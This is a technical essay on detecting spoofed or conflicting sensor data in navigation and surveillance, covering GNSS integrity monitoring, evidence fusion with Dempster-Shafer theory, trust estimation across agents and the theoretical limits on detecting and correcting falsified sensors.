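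Another check looks for objects that one source reports and a second source should detect but doesn't. If a radar normally detects a ship of a certain size on 90 per cent of sweeps, five misses in a row would happen by chance only once in 100,000 times, so the broadcast position is very doubtful. If the radar detects such ships only half the time, five misses in a row would happen about 3 per cent of the time, and ten about 0.1 per cent. These figures assume that misses are independent, but a radar will miss a ship behind a headland on every sweep, so the software also needs data on which areas the radar can cover from its position.

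Missing broadcasts are harder to interpret, partly because small vessels may not carry AIS. Winkel and colleagues found an area of about 25 by 50 km near St Petersburg with no reported positions for three days. Interference or poor reception at the shore stations could explain the gap, and they could not tell which from AIS alone.

### A receiver that rejects its own position

Aviation has long had equipment that can flag its own output as unusable. One example is receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which checks whether the satellite signals reaching a GNSS receiver are consistent with each other. *Real-Time Rejection and Mitigation of Time Synchronization Attacks* (2018) describes RAIM checks as typical in off-the-shelf GPS receivers and the usual first defence against malicious signals.

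The receiver measures its apparent distance from each satellite. It needs at least four satellites because it has to solve for four unknowns, three for its position and one for its clock error. With exactly four, some position will fit the measurements perfectly even if one of them is badly wrong. A fifth satellite makes it possible to check whether the measurements agree. The receiver finds the position that best fits all five distances, then calculates each satellite's residual, the difference between the measured distance and the distance from the computed position.

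Next, the receiver adds up the squared, normalised residuals to get a test score and compares it with a threshold. With eight satellites, the score follows a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom, because the solution uses four of the eight measurements. Aviation uses a false-alarm rate of 1 in 15,000, which gives a threshold of about 24.4 here. If the score is higher, the receiver warns the pilot.

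A receiver with at least six satellites may also be able to find the faulty one by leaving out each satellite in turn and checking whether the others agree. Five satellites aren't enough, because leaving one out leaves four, and any four will fit perfectly. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) distinguishes residual-based RAIM from solution-separation RAIM, which compares positions computed from different subsets of satellites. Some versions also use a sliding window to find outliers in GPS and inertial data.

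Passing the test does not guarantee an accurate position, because a fault may be too small to detect. The receiver therefore calculates, for each satellite, how far a fault could shift the computed position before the test would probably catch it. The worst case determines the protection level, a radius around the computed position that should contain the true position with very high probability. This radius depends on the threshold, the expected noise and the positions of the satellites. The radius may be large even when all the signals are sound, if most of the satellites are in one part of the sky.

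Finally, the receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit, the largest position error acceptable for the current phase of flight. Typical horizontal limits are 2 nautical miles en route, 1 near an airport and 0.3 on approach. The same protection level of 0.5 nautical miles is therefore good enough en route and near an airport, but not on approach.

RAIM can therefore withhold its approval either because the signals disagree or because there are too few well-placed satellites to detect a disagreement reliably. A decision-support system could make the same distinction. It might withhold a ship's identity because radar contradicts the broadcast, or because no radar covers the area and nothing can check it.

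RAIM's designers were mainly concerned with satellite faults. A satellite can broadcast slightly wrong information, and GPS may not warn users quickly enough. Such faults are rare and usually affect one satellite at a time, so a receiver can detect the faulty signal by comparing it with the others. Civil aviation versions of RAIM generally check for only one faulty satellite.

A coordinated spoof breaks this assumption. If all the counterfeit signals are consistent with the same false position, the residuals are small and the test passes. The protection level does not reflect the error either, because it is calculated from the apparent satellite geometry and normal noise. The receiver could report that it is within 0.1 nautical miles of a point 20 nautical miles away. In a partial spoof, if six of eight signals are false but agree with each other, a routine that keeps the largest consistent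 group could discard the two real ones.

AIS messages include a flag for receiver integrity monitoring and a bit that shows whether the position is accurate to within 10 m. Both are useful for ordinary faults, but a ship with a spoofed receiver can broadcast a false position with a favourable flag, because that receiver may supply both.

### Comparing satellite positions with measured motion

To detect a coordinated spoof, the receiver needs information from outside the satellite signals. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation, from which software can estimate movement and compare it with the movement reported by GNSS. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes such a test on three smartphones. When the spoofing signal was strong, the residuals (the differences between the two estimates) reliably exceeded the threshold on all three phones. But residuals also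 rose when the real signals were weak or reflected off nearby surfaces, which happens often in cities.

An outage can resemble spoofing too. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) analyses a ship's receiver that keeps reporting its last position after losing the satellites. The gap between that position and the ship's real position grows at the ship's speed, about 460 m a minute at 15 knots. This produces the same residual as a false position that moves away from the ship at that speed. The monitor correctly raises an alarm, but it needs other data, such as the number of satellites received, to distinguish an outage from spoofing.

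Drones use similar tests to decide whether to accept a GPS measurement. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) studied PX4, a widely used autopilot, in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*. PX4 calculates a test ratio from the residual and leaves the measurement out of its position estimate if the ratio is above 1. If measurements keep failing the test, PX4 treats GPS as faulty or spoofed. This is a limited form of abstention, since the drone can continue to fly while it ignores one source.

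In simulation, Jung and colleagues fed PX4 a false position that changed gradually. The test ratio stayed below 1, so the autopilot kept accepting the measurements, and its estimate ended up roughly 39 m from the drone's true position. They then gave similar errors to a neural network that steered a simulated drone around obstacles using a depth image and the drone's distance and direction to its target. In both layouts they tested, the drone hit an obstacle that it avoided without the false positions.

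The attacker never falsified the depth image, which still showed the obstacle. But the network combined the image with the false position to produce a single steering command, and no separate step checked one against the other. The result shows that a collision is possible but gives little indication of how likely one is. Jung and colleagues simulated the autopilot and the neural network separately and never ran the full chain together. They also assumed that the attacker could track the drone's true position from outside. The paper's figures for the size of the shift differ by a factor of ten in places.

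Two 2026 papers try to detect gradual errors from changes in the residual. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) compare the distance and direction a car has moved according to GNSS with those measured by its onboard sensors. They normalise the difference by its expected covariance, as in the ship example. They also calculate how much the residual has changed since the previous step, and how much that change has itself changed. A neural network estimates the probability of spoofing from these three quantities over ten steps and other data such as signal quality.

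Comparing movement instead of position can miss a constant error. If a false position is a constant 200 m from the truth, the residual is large when the error begins, then returns to normal because the false position now moves exactly as the car does. The detector has to catch the error while it is growing or keep a record of it. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) keep such a record with a running total much like CUSUM, in which above-normal residuals build up and may fade over time.

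Both papers use AV-GPS, a public collection of real vehicle recordings made with and without GPS spoofing. Dataset 1 has 62,042 samples, and the researchers used part of it for training. Dataset 2 has 6,890 samples from another location, where trees partly blocked the sky. Dataset 3 is a single drive of 636 samples with two attacks. The table gives the share of normal samples each detector wrongly flagged and the share of spoofed samples it missed.

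| Test data | Encoding paper: false alarms | Encoding paper: missed | Modeling paper: false alarms | Modeling paper: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, held-out part | 0.9% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 15.2% |
| Dataset 2 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Dataset 3 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 12.7% | 17.0% |

The results on Dataset 1 are good. The encoding paper reports an F1 score of 0.9535, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of spoofed samples caught, and 1 is perfect. Its F1 on Dataset 3 is 0.9777, and its method detected the two attacks there after four and three steps. The modeling paper reports an AUROC of 0.9932 on Dataset 1, meaning a random spoofed sample would score higher than a random normal one 99.3 per cent of the time.

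False alarms are the main weakness. Both detectors have a low false-alarm rate on Dataset 1, but each reaches about 12.6 per cent on a different one of the other datasets. At that rate, the system with 1,000 tracks would produce about 760 false alarms a minute. Simpler methods also did better in the difficult cases. On Dataset 2, three of the four standard neural networks in the encoding paper had fewer false alarms than the new method, and the best had a rate of 9.0 per cent. On Dataset 3, an existing detector based on a Kalman filter caught both attacks with no false alarms. Its average delay was 25.5 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for the modeling paper's detector.

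The evidence for using the rate of change is mixed. When Sabir and colleagues removed both change measures from the encoding detector, the share of missed samples on Dataset 1 rose from 4.3 to 7.7 per cent and false alarms barely changed. In the modeling paper, removing them raised false alarms from 0.3 to 32.7 per cent, but AUROC fell only from 0.9932 to 0.9876, so the detector could still separate spoofed from normal samples almost as well. Most of the extra false alarms probably came from a badly placed alarm threshold.

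The case for accumulating evidence over time is stronger. Without the running total, the modeling paper's detector caught only 12 per cent of spoofed samples on Dataset 1, down from 85 per cent, and it missed half of the attacks entirely. Its AUROC also fell to 0.8814, so a different threshold would not have fixed the problem. This is consistent with the calculation for the displaced ship, where a total over twenty reports caught an error that single tests usually missed. Both detectors are designed for an attacker who cannot alter the car's motion sensors, and neither paper tests them against one who can.

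## Testing whether sources agree on identity

Residual tests work for positions because software can measure the distance between two positions and compare it with each sensor's known typical error. There is no such distance between two labels, such as when a camera classifier may label an approaching aircraft a fighter while the aircraft's own broadcast identifies it as an airliner. However, most sources can supply a number for how strongly their data support each possible label, and software can compare those numbers.

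### Combining beliefs and measuring conflict

Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, is a common way to do this. It divides each source's belief, which totals 1, into shares called masses. A mass can go to a single type, a group such as "fighter or airliner", or the full list of types, which means "unknown". If a camera is in thick haze, its whole mass can go to "unknown". With ordinary probabilities over three types, the camera would probably give each a third, which would look the same as good evidence that all three were equally likely.

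To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one by every mass from the other and gives each product to the types that the two have in common. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, write it as:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B)·m₂(C) / (1 − K), summed over all B and C whose overlap is A

K = Σ m₁(B)·m₂(C), summed over all B and C with no overlap

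Suppose the camera assigns 0.7 to fighter and 0.3 to unknown, and the broadcast assigns 0.6 to airliner and 0.4 to unknown. An unknown aircraft could be a fighter, so 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 goes to fighter. In the same way, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 goes to airliner, and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 stays on unknown. The remaining product, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, is the conflict mass K, because no aircraft is both a fighter and an airliner. The rule discards K and divides the other products by 0.58 so that they add up to 1. The fused result is 0.48 for fighter, 0.31 for airliner and 0.21 for unknown.

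K is a poor measure of disagreement, although it seems a natural counterpart to the residual score. If both sources put 0.5 on fighter and 0.5 on airliner, they agree perfectly, but K is still 0.5. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) also criticises K for ignoring the internal structure of masses on groups of types. In *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024) instead multiply the difference between two sources' probabilities by how certain both sources are. Their measure is 0 in the fighter and airliner example.

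### Zadeh's example

The best-known problem with Dempster's rule comes from an example that Lotfi Zadeh published in 1979. In a version of it for the aircraft, the camera assigns 0.99 to fighter and 0.01 to drone, and the broadcast assigns 0.99 to airliner and 0.01 to drone. Drone is the only identity they share, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is the conflict, K. The rule then divides 0.0001 by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, so the fused belief in drone is exactly 1. The display would therefore show a drone with complete certainty, although each source gave that identity only 1 per cent.

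Changing the numbers doesn't help much. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) points out that the result in such cases can be completely independent of the masses. If each source put 0.1 or even 0.5 on drone, the fused belief would still be 1. If either put exactly 0, K would be 1 and the rule would give no result, because it would divide by zero.

*An Introduction to the DSm Theory* argues that the rule fails to respond to new sources when conflict is high, so further evidence may not help either. In the example, the belief in "drone" would stay at 1 even if a third source, or a hundred more like it, assigned 0.99 to fighter and 0.01 to drone.

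Researchers disagree about whether the rule itself is at fault. Several of the critical papers promote a rival method, Dezert-Smarandache theory (DSmT). One of them, *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, accepts that users should check K before they trust a result, but objects that no theory gives a cut-off. With a limit of 0.70, a user would accept a result at 0.6999 and reject one at 0.7001. Residual thresholds are just as abrupt, so this is not a strong objection. It matters more that a threshold on K, unlike a residual threshold, comes with no expected false-alarm rate. A designer would have to measure that rate by recording how often K exceeds the threshold when both sources are sound.

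Defenders of the rule can blame the inputs instead. A mass of 0 on airliner means that the camera's data rule out an airliner. If both sources are fully reliable and the aircraft must be one of the three types, a drone is the only possibility left and the rule's result is correct. But few cameras' data could justify a mass of 0. Moving 0.01 of each source's mass from the type it rated most likely to the type it had ruled out changes the fused result to 0.497 for fighter, 0.497 for airliner and 0.005 for drone.

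*DSmT* reports that one defender, Haenni, called Zadeh's example misleading, and replies that he solved only a modified version. That reply does not answer his criticism if the original inputs were unreasonable. But Haenni's defence requires fully reliable sources, which a system cannot assume it has when someone may be spoofing them.

Shafer's own remedy is discounting, in which the software multiplies each of a source's masses by a reliability figure between 0 and 1 and moves the rest to "unknown". Other remedies leave the sources' masses unchanged but reassign the conflicting mass when combining them. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* and *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compare several of these on a version of Zadeh's example with 0.9 and 0.1. The table applies them to the aircraft.

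| Method | Treatment of the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | Discards it | Drone 1 |
| Discount both sources by 10 per cent, then apply Dempster's rule | Discards it, but K falls to 0.81 | Fighter 0.469, airliner 0.469, unknown 0.053, drone 0.010 |
| Smets's rule | Leaves it on no type at all | No type 0.9999, drone 0.0001 |
| Yager's rule | Moves it to "unknown" | Unknown 0.9999, drone 0.0001 |
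| Dubois and Prade's rule | Moves it to the pair of types in dispute | "Fighter or airliner" 0.980, each other pair 0.010, drone 0.0001 |

Smets's rule allows for an aircraft of a type missing from the list. Yager's rule makes abstention easy, since the software can withhold a label whenever the belief assigned to "unknown" is too high. Bhutia and colleagues object that this often leaves a pilot with nothing to act on. They instead assign conflicting belief to groups of similar types, and start a new evidence set when the latest evidence differs too much from the old. They report 88 per cent accuracy on eight types of aircraft, but they generated the data themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of performance against spoofing. Grouping similar types also works better when sensors mistake one kind of fighter for another than when an aircraft sends a false identity, which may put very different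 types in conflict. Dubois and Prade's rule handles false identities well, because an officer can see that the choice is, for example, between a fighter and an airliner.

### The same example in Bayesian fusion

Ordinary probability also has this problem. Bhutia and colleagues note that Dempster-Shafer theory reduces to ordinary probability when all the belief is on single types. For each type of aircraft, Bayesian fusion multiplies together the likelihoods of the sources' reports.

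Suppose a camera reports "fighter" for 99 per cent of fighters, 1 per cent of drones and no airliners, while the broadcast indicates "airliner" for 99 per cent of airliners, 1 per cent of drones and no fighters. If both reports concern the same aircraft, the software multiplies their likelihoods and gets 0 for a fighter, 0 for an airliner and 0.0001 for a drone. It then weights these by how common each type is and normalises them. The result is a probability of 1 for a drone, however rare drones are, as long as they are possible.

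Whatever the aircraft is, the chance of this pair of reports is at most 1 in 10,000, which is a warning that the reports are incoherent. The calculation produces this figure before normalising, but normalising removes it from the output, so the designer has to save it separately.

A designer can also include the possibility of a bad source in the model. Suppose each source independently has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty or deceived, and a bad source reports each type equally often. If the three types are equally common, the probabilities are 48.7 per cent for fighter, 48.7 per cent for airliner and 2.6 per cent for drone. The probability that at least one source is bad is 98.5 per cent, but the calculation does not show which. These figures depend on the assumed fault rate, and 1 per cent could be far too low in an area with heavy spoofing.

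### How learned fusion can hide a conflict

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, describe three levels of fusion. Low-level fusion combines raw data, intermediate fusion combines features extracted from it, and high-level fusion combines separate conclusions. Software can calculate K only if there is a separate conclusion for each source, and a neural network that fuses the inputs earlier may produce just one set of scores.

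Suppose a simple network adds up scores from a camera and a broadcast. The camera data add 8 to the score for fighter, the broadcast adds 5 to the score for airliner, and the score for drone is 0. Softmax, the standard function for turning scores into probabilities, gives fighter 95 per cent. It gives the same probabilities for scores of 3, 0 and −5, which could come from mild evidence for a fighter and none for an airliner, because only the differences between the scores matter. A sharp conflict and a mild preference can therefore produce the same label with the same confidence. A more complex network could learn to reduce its confidence when sources conflict, but probably only if its training data included such conflicts.

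Direct evidence on this point is limited. Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, argue that existing drone detectors "cannot express doubt when streams disagree". They give this as their reason for building a different detector, but do not test whether existing detectors have this limitation.

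Conflict between sources can also disappear in high-level fusion. Many recent systems use evidential networks, which output an amount of evidence for each type instead of a probability. Uncertainty is the number of types divided by the sum of the total evidence and the number of types. With two types and 98 units of evidence for one of them, it is 2/(98 + 2), or 2 per cent.

Now suppose one network has 98 units of evidence for fighter and another has 98 for airliner. Adding the evidence reduces the uncertainty to 1 per cent, even though the networks contradict each other. Dempster's rule gives the same result. Averaging the evidence leaves the uncertainty at 2 per cent, because the fused uncertainty is the harmonic mean of the separate ones, as Bezirganyan and colleagues prove. Their alternative, discounted belief fusion, discounts conflicting sources before averaging them. The simplest version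 multiplies each source's beliefs by 1 − K, which raises the uncertainty to 96 per cent.

Some systems still use Dempster's rule, although *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026) criticises evidential systems that use it for underestimating uncertainty when sources conflict. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) uses it to combine sensors that look for drones. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) prefers it to Yager's rule because normalising "strictly penalizes conflicting evidence", but in the example above, normalising did the opposite and halved the uncertainty. The emotion-recognition system also calculates the average conflict between pairs of sources as a separate figure, which is a better safeguard than normalising.

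### A test with colour and thermal video

Suttorp and colleagues tested whether discounting improves a drone detector. They used Anti-UAV, a dataset of 318 paired colour and thermal videos, and kept 91 pairs for the final test. A separate neural network processed each video stream and produced a belief that a drone was present, a belief that it was absent and an uncertainty. The researchers combined the streams in four ways: a plain average, a learned weighting, an average weighted by uncertainty, and the same weighted average after discounting for conflict. They trained and tested everything with three random seeds.

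Combining the thermal and colour streams improved detection. The combined streams scored 0.670 on a measure that rewards accurate boxes around the drone and penalises missed drones, compared with 0.604 for thermal alone and 0.598 for colour alone. All four fusion methods got the same score because the conflict between the streams never exceeded about one in eight million, which left them nothing to discount.

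The researchers give two reasons. First, a drone was visible in about 94 per cent of colour frames and 99 per cent of thermal frames, so there was rarely a reason for the two streams to conflict. Second, when one network detected nothing, the software treated this as complete uncertainty instead of evidence that no drone was there. This made the conflict zero by definition, however confident the other network was. Only one of the two networks detected a drone in 16 to 22 per cent of the test frames.

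Treating a missed detection as uncertainty prevents a blinded camera from overriding another sensor's detection of a real drone, but it also leads to more false detections. In frames without a drone, the colour network was right 94 per cent of the time and the thermal network 89 per cent, but the fused system was right only 69 per cent of the time.

The system also had a rule to report no drone when the fused uncertainty was too high. With discounting, this rule never took effect, because uncertainty in the frames where it could have applied never exceeded 0.046, below the lowest threshold tried, 0.05. The researchers suggest counting weak detections as partial evidence against a drone, but have not tested this.

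The experiment therefore can't show whether discounting helps when sources actually conflict. It does show that the treatment of missing detections can determine whether software registers a conflict. Suppose a false AIS broadcast places a ship in clear view of a shore radar. If the software treats the lack of an echo as "unknown", it will register no conflict. The software can count the missing echo as evidence only if it has information about what the radar should have detected.

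### Estimating trust in each source

Hallyburton and Pajic based MATE, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, on comparing what a source reported with what it should have seen. Vehicles and roadside sensors, called agents, send tracks to a central computer, which estimates how far it can trust each agent and each track. Hallyburton and Pajic assume that an attacker already controls some of the agents and has valid security keys, so checking who sent a message doesn't help.

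It represents trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 (complete distrust) to 1 (complete trust). Two numbers, α and β, act roughly as counts of favourable and unfavourable observations. Average trust is α/(α + β), and the curve narrows as observations build up. A new agent and one with a long, mixed record can both have an average trust of 0.5, but the estimate for the new agent is much less certain.

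The trust estimates drift back towards a default value over time, because an agent that was honest a minute ago may not be now. At each step, each agent uses its own lidar data to work out which areas it can see, allowing for buildings and vehicles that block its view, and sends the result to the computer along with its tracks. Trust in an object's track rises when an agent reports the object, falls when an agent should have seen it but didn't report it, and stays the same when the object is out of view. More trusted agents have more influence, and an agent's own trust rises when it reports trusted tracks and falls when it misses them.

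Suppose a new track starts with α = 1 and β = 1, and three agents, each with a trust of 0.8, should be able to see the object. One reports it and two don't, so α rises by 0.8 to 1.8, β rises by 1.6 to 2.6, and trust in the track falls from 0.50 to 0.41. Hallyburton and Pajic also allow extra weight for unfavourable observations, so that trust falls faster than it builds. With a weight of 3 in this example, β rises to 5.8 and trust falls to 0.24.

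The fusion software then uses these estimates to reduce the effect of reports from distrusted agents by scaling down the Kalman filter's correction. It also flags tracks with low trust, but keeps following them so that it can still use them to assess the agents.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE at road junctions in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four agents in each scene. They randomly varied the attacks to create hundreds of versions of the scenes for tuning, and presented three test cases in detail. Their error measure combines position errors with penalties for false and missing objects.

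In the first case, one agent reported stationary objects that did not exist. MATE removed 94 per cent of the extra error that the attack caused, which is the paper's headline figure. In the second, two of the four agents reported false moving objects, and MATE removed 76 per cent of the extra error. In the third, one agent hid two real objects. This barely changed the fused picture because other agents could still detect them, but trust in the agent that hid them fell quickly.

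The paper also claims that MATE detects compromised agents with "near 90% accuracy". That figure seems to refer to scores of 87 per cent for agents and 92 per cent for tracks in the first case. Those scores measure how close the estimated trust was to the correct value of 0 or 1, not the share of compromised agents that MATE detected. The three cases had only four compromised agents in total.

MATE also depends on overlapping views, because no other agent can confirm or contradict a report of an object that only one agent can see. Several attackers who report the same false object can increase trust in it, much as they could win a majority vote. Every trust update depends on information about what each agent can see, but Hallyburton and Pajic did not test what happens when that information is false.

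### A confidence score for ships

Walter and colleagues use a simpler method in their Data Fusion Cyber Resilience system, which is meant to help remote vessel operators. Separate image models detect contacts in the camera picture, the radar display and the AIS display. Each contact starts with its model's confidence score, from 0 to 1. The software then checks whether other sensors detect the contact, whether the positions match, and whether the ship's size in the AIS message fits the radar echo. Each check adds a fixed amount to the score if the contact passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails. The operator sees the adjusted score, and suspicious contacts stay on the display.

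With an adjustment of 0.3, a false AIS contact with a confidence of 0.75 drops to 0 if it fails all three checks. If the false contact is a tanker placed beside a real buoy, the buoy's echo lets it pass the first two checks, and it fails only the size check. The paper's step-by-step procedure caps the score at 1 after each check, which gives a final score of 0.7. Its summary formula applies the cap only at the end, which gives 1. To lower the false tanker's confidence substantially in either version, the designer would have to make the size penalty much larger.

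The researchers collected their data with *Bauza*, an uncrewed vessel, in a test area near Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. The figures below come from controlled tests on recorded scenes, not from the demonstrations they also ran at sea. The error is the average squared difference between the confidence and the correct answer, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one.

| Test | Error without the checks | Error with the checks | Change | Conventional defence |
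|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | −29% | None |
| Small changes across the image | 0.499 | 0.323 | −35% | 0.195 with JPEG compression |
| Deceptive patch in the camera image | 0.254 | 0.000 | −100% | 0.199 with training on such patches |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.513 | 0.000 | −100% | None |
| Three false signals | 0.645 | 0.514 | −20% | None |
| Five false signals | 0.622 | 0.444 | −29% | None |

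The system worked best when nothing else supported a false contact. The patch affected only the camera, so radar and AIS had no matching contact. The paper's claim of up to a 100 per cent reduction for spoofing applies only to a single false signal. Walter and colleagues suggest that more false signals give the checks more information. That fits the improvement from three signals to five, but both results are much worse than the result for one, probably because several false signals sometimes matched each other and passed the checks.

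JPEG compression did better against small changes across the image, which it partly removes. But its results varied more, and Walter and colleagues warn that it can also erase small, distant vessels.

The study found no loss of accuracy. Average confidence in real contacts rose, and the underlying image models stayed the same, whereas training the camera model on deceptive patches slightly reduced its normal accuracy. But the standard deviation of the errors for real contacts rose from 0.17 to 0.24, so some real contacts may have scored worse than before. A small boat with no AIS and a weak radar echo would be at particular risk. The checks also increased average processing time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds.

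A single score also makes it hard to tell a conflict from weak evidence. If each passed check adds 0.1 and each failed check subtracts 0.1, a clear contact at 0.8 that fails all three checks ends at 0.5, and so does a faint contact at 0.4 that passes two and fails one. The operator would need to see the check results alongside the score to know which contact the sensors contradict.

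## What disagreement proves, and deception that produces none

A failed check on position or identity shows that a report is false or that the software's assumptions about its sensors are wrong. It often doesn't show which report to drop. Identifying a false source takes a larger number of reliable sources than detecting that there is one.

### Voting with intervals

Suppose each source gives the cargo ship's distance from the harbour as an interval, which contains the true distance whenever the source is working properly. Radar gives 8–12 km and the AIS broadcast gives 20–24 km. The intervals don't overlap, so at least one is wrong, but the reports don't show which, and both could be. Averaging the midpoints would give 16 km, which is outside both intervals.

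A camera now gives a distance of 11–13 km. If at most one of the three sources is wrong, the ship's true distance must lie where at least two of the intervals overlap, which is 11–12 km. The broadcast is therefore false, and the software has corrected the error as well as detecting it.

The computer scientist Keith Marzullo published a general form of this rule in 1990. Given n intervals, of which at most f are wrong, the software reports the shortest interval that covers every value lying in at least n − f of them.

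The reports don't show what f is. They prove that the broadcast is false only if at most one source can be wrong. If two of the three could be wrong, the true distance could be anywhere in 8–13 km or 20–24 km, and Marzullo's rule gives 8–24 km, so the reports prove very little. Radar and camera still agree, but someone may have deceived both, which would leave the broadcast as the only true report.

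Even with a single fault, the software can't always tell which source is wrong. If the intervals are 8–12, 11–15 and 14–18 km, the outer two don't overlap, so one of them is wrong and the middle one is correct. The true distance is either 11–12 or 14–15 km, and the rule reports 11–15 km.

Real sensor errors also rarely have hard limits. If each interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true distance, the intervals from three sound and independent sensors will all contain it only 86 per cent of the time. With wider intervals, the vote would reject fewer sound sensors but would also let larger deceptions through.

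### How many false sources a system can detect or correct

If each of p sources can determine an object's position alone and there is no noise, the software can detect up to p − 1 false sources and correct for any number below p/2.

A false position changes what every source should report, so even one sound source contradicts the others. If all the sources are false and agree with each other, there is no contradiction by which to detect the deception.

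Correction fails much earlier. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) states that reconstruction is impossible once half or more of the sensors are under attack. If two of four sources place a ship at A and the other two place it at B, the data fit an attack on either pair equally well.

| Sources, each sufficient alone | False sources the software can always detect | False sources it can always correct | Detectable but not always correctable |
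|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Up to 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Up to 3 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 5 | Up to 4 | Up to 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 7 | Up to 6 | Up to 3 | 4 to 6 |

*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) derives these limits from the theory of error-correcting codes. If any two valid messages differ in at least d symbols, a receiver can detect up to d − 1 wrong symbols and correct fewer than d/2. Here each sensor's record counts as one symbol. *Linear system security* (Tang, Kuijper and colleagues, 2017) calls the equivalent of d the security index. In its example, a system with seven sensors has an index of five, so an attacker would have to corrupt at least three sensors to prevent correction and at least five to escape detection.

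The index equals the number of sensors only if each is sufficient alone, and many are not. A direction finder gives only a bearing, so it takes two to fix a position. Under the general rule of Mishra and colleagues, if any p − θ of the p sensors are enough, the software can detect up to θ false ones and correct fewer than (θ + 1)/2. With five direction finders, any two are normally enough, so θ is 3 and the software can detect three false bearings but correct only one. With five radars, each sufficient alone, it could detect four false reports and correct two.

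Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove that the number of attacked sensors that can be corrected is always below p/2, where p is the total number of sensors, and that almost all linear systems reach the largest whole number under that limit. They assume an exact model of how the system moves, an attacker who controls the same set of sensors throughout, and no noise. Their method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data. This is reasonable when attacks on many sensors are unlikely, but if most of the sensors are false and agree with each other, the method identifies the sound ones as false.

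Finding the smallest set can take far too long with many sensors, so Fawzi and colleagues also developed a faster approximate method. They tested it on a simulated power network with 35 sensors, with 200 runs for each number of attacked sensors. The method recovered the correct state every time with up to four attacked sensors, and in more than 90 per cent of runs with up to twelve.

However, they exempted one sensor from attack, because the other 34 cannot determine the network's state without it. If an attacker could choose any sensor, the software could not be sure of correcting even one compromised sensor. The number of sensors is therefore a poor guide to resilience until the designer has checked what the system can still work out after losing each one.

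### When the software can detect an error but not repair it

The case for abstaining is strongest between the two limits. If four equally capable sources split two against two, the software can establish that at least two are false, but any single position it displays is a guess. It could show both positions and withhold any advice that depends on choosing between them. Trust estimates like those in MATE might favour one pair, but they rely on evidence from outside the four reports.

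A three-to-one split is harder to judge because it fits either one false source or three false sources that agree with each other. The split does not show how many sources are false, so the software can correct the picture only if the designer has good reason to rule out three false sources. If three sources are in fact false, the correction removes the one true report and leaves no visible conflict.

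Noise blurs both limits. Without it, two uncorrupted sensors would give identical readings, and any difference would reveal a fault. Because noise makes uncorrupted sensors differ too, Mishra and colleagues run a separate Kalman filter for every group of sensors that would remain after discarding the largest number that might be corrupted. They accept a group if its residuals over a period are about as large as uncorrupted sensors would produce.

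With noise, the guarantee is weaker. Given a long enough record, the estimate from an accepted group will very probably be almost as accurate as one from the least accurate group of sound sensors of the same size. A watchkeeper who has to act within a minute may not have a long enough record. The accepted group may also still contain a falsified sensor, if the false data have little effect on the estimate.

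In one simulation, Mishra and colleagues attacked two of five sensors with random signals and tested all ten groups of three. Only the group made up of the three sensors that weren't attacked passed. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of sensors, reaching 3,003 for 15 sensors with five under attack. A search method that ruled out many groups at once took about a tenth as long as testing them one by one.

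### Agreement from a common cause

The limits are on the number of false sources, but one cause can corrupt several at once. Suppose a traffic centre gets the cargo ship's position from radar, from AIS, from the shipping company's tracking service, and from an officer who reads it off the bridge display over the radio. The last three all come from the ship's GNSS receiver. If someone spoofs that receiver, the false position wins a vote by three to one, and a trust estimate based on agreement would lower trust in the radar.

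It is more accurate to count independent sources, and the centre has only two, radar and GNSS. It can therefore detect that one source is false but cannot correct the error. When the two conflict, the centre should treat the ship's position as unresolved, however many displays repeat the GNSS fix.

Common causes also greatly increase the chance that every source is wrong at once. If three sources are each wrong 1 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three are wrong one time in a million. A shared fault that affects all three 0.1 per cent of the time raises this to about one in 1,000.

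The shared weakness doesn't have to be electronic. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists three papers on physical objects that a car's camera and lidar both fail to detect. The sensors work on different principles, and neither receives a false signal, yet both indicate a clear road.

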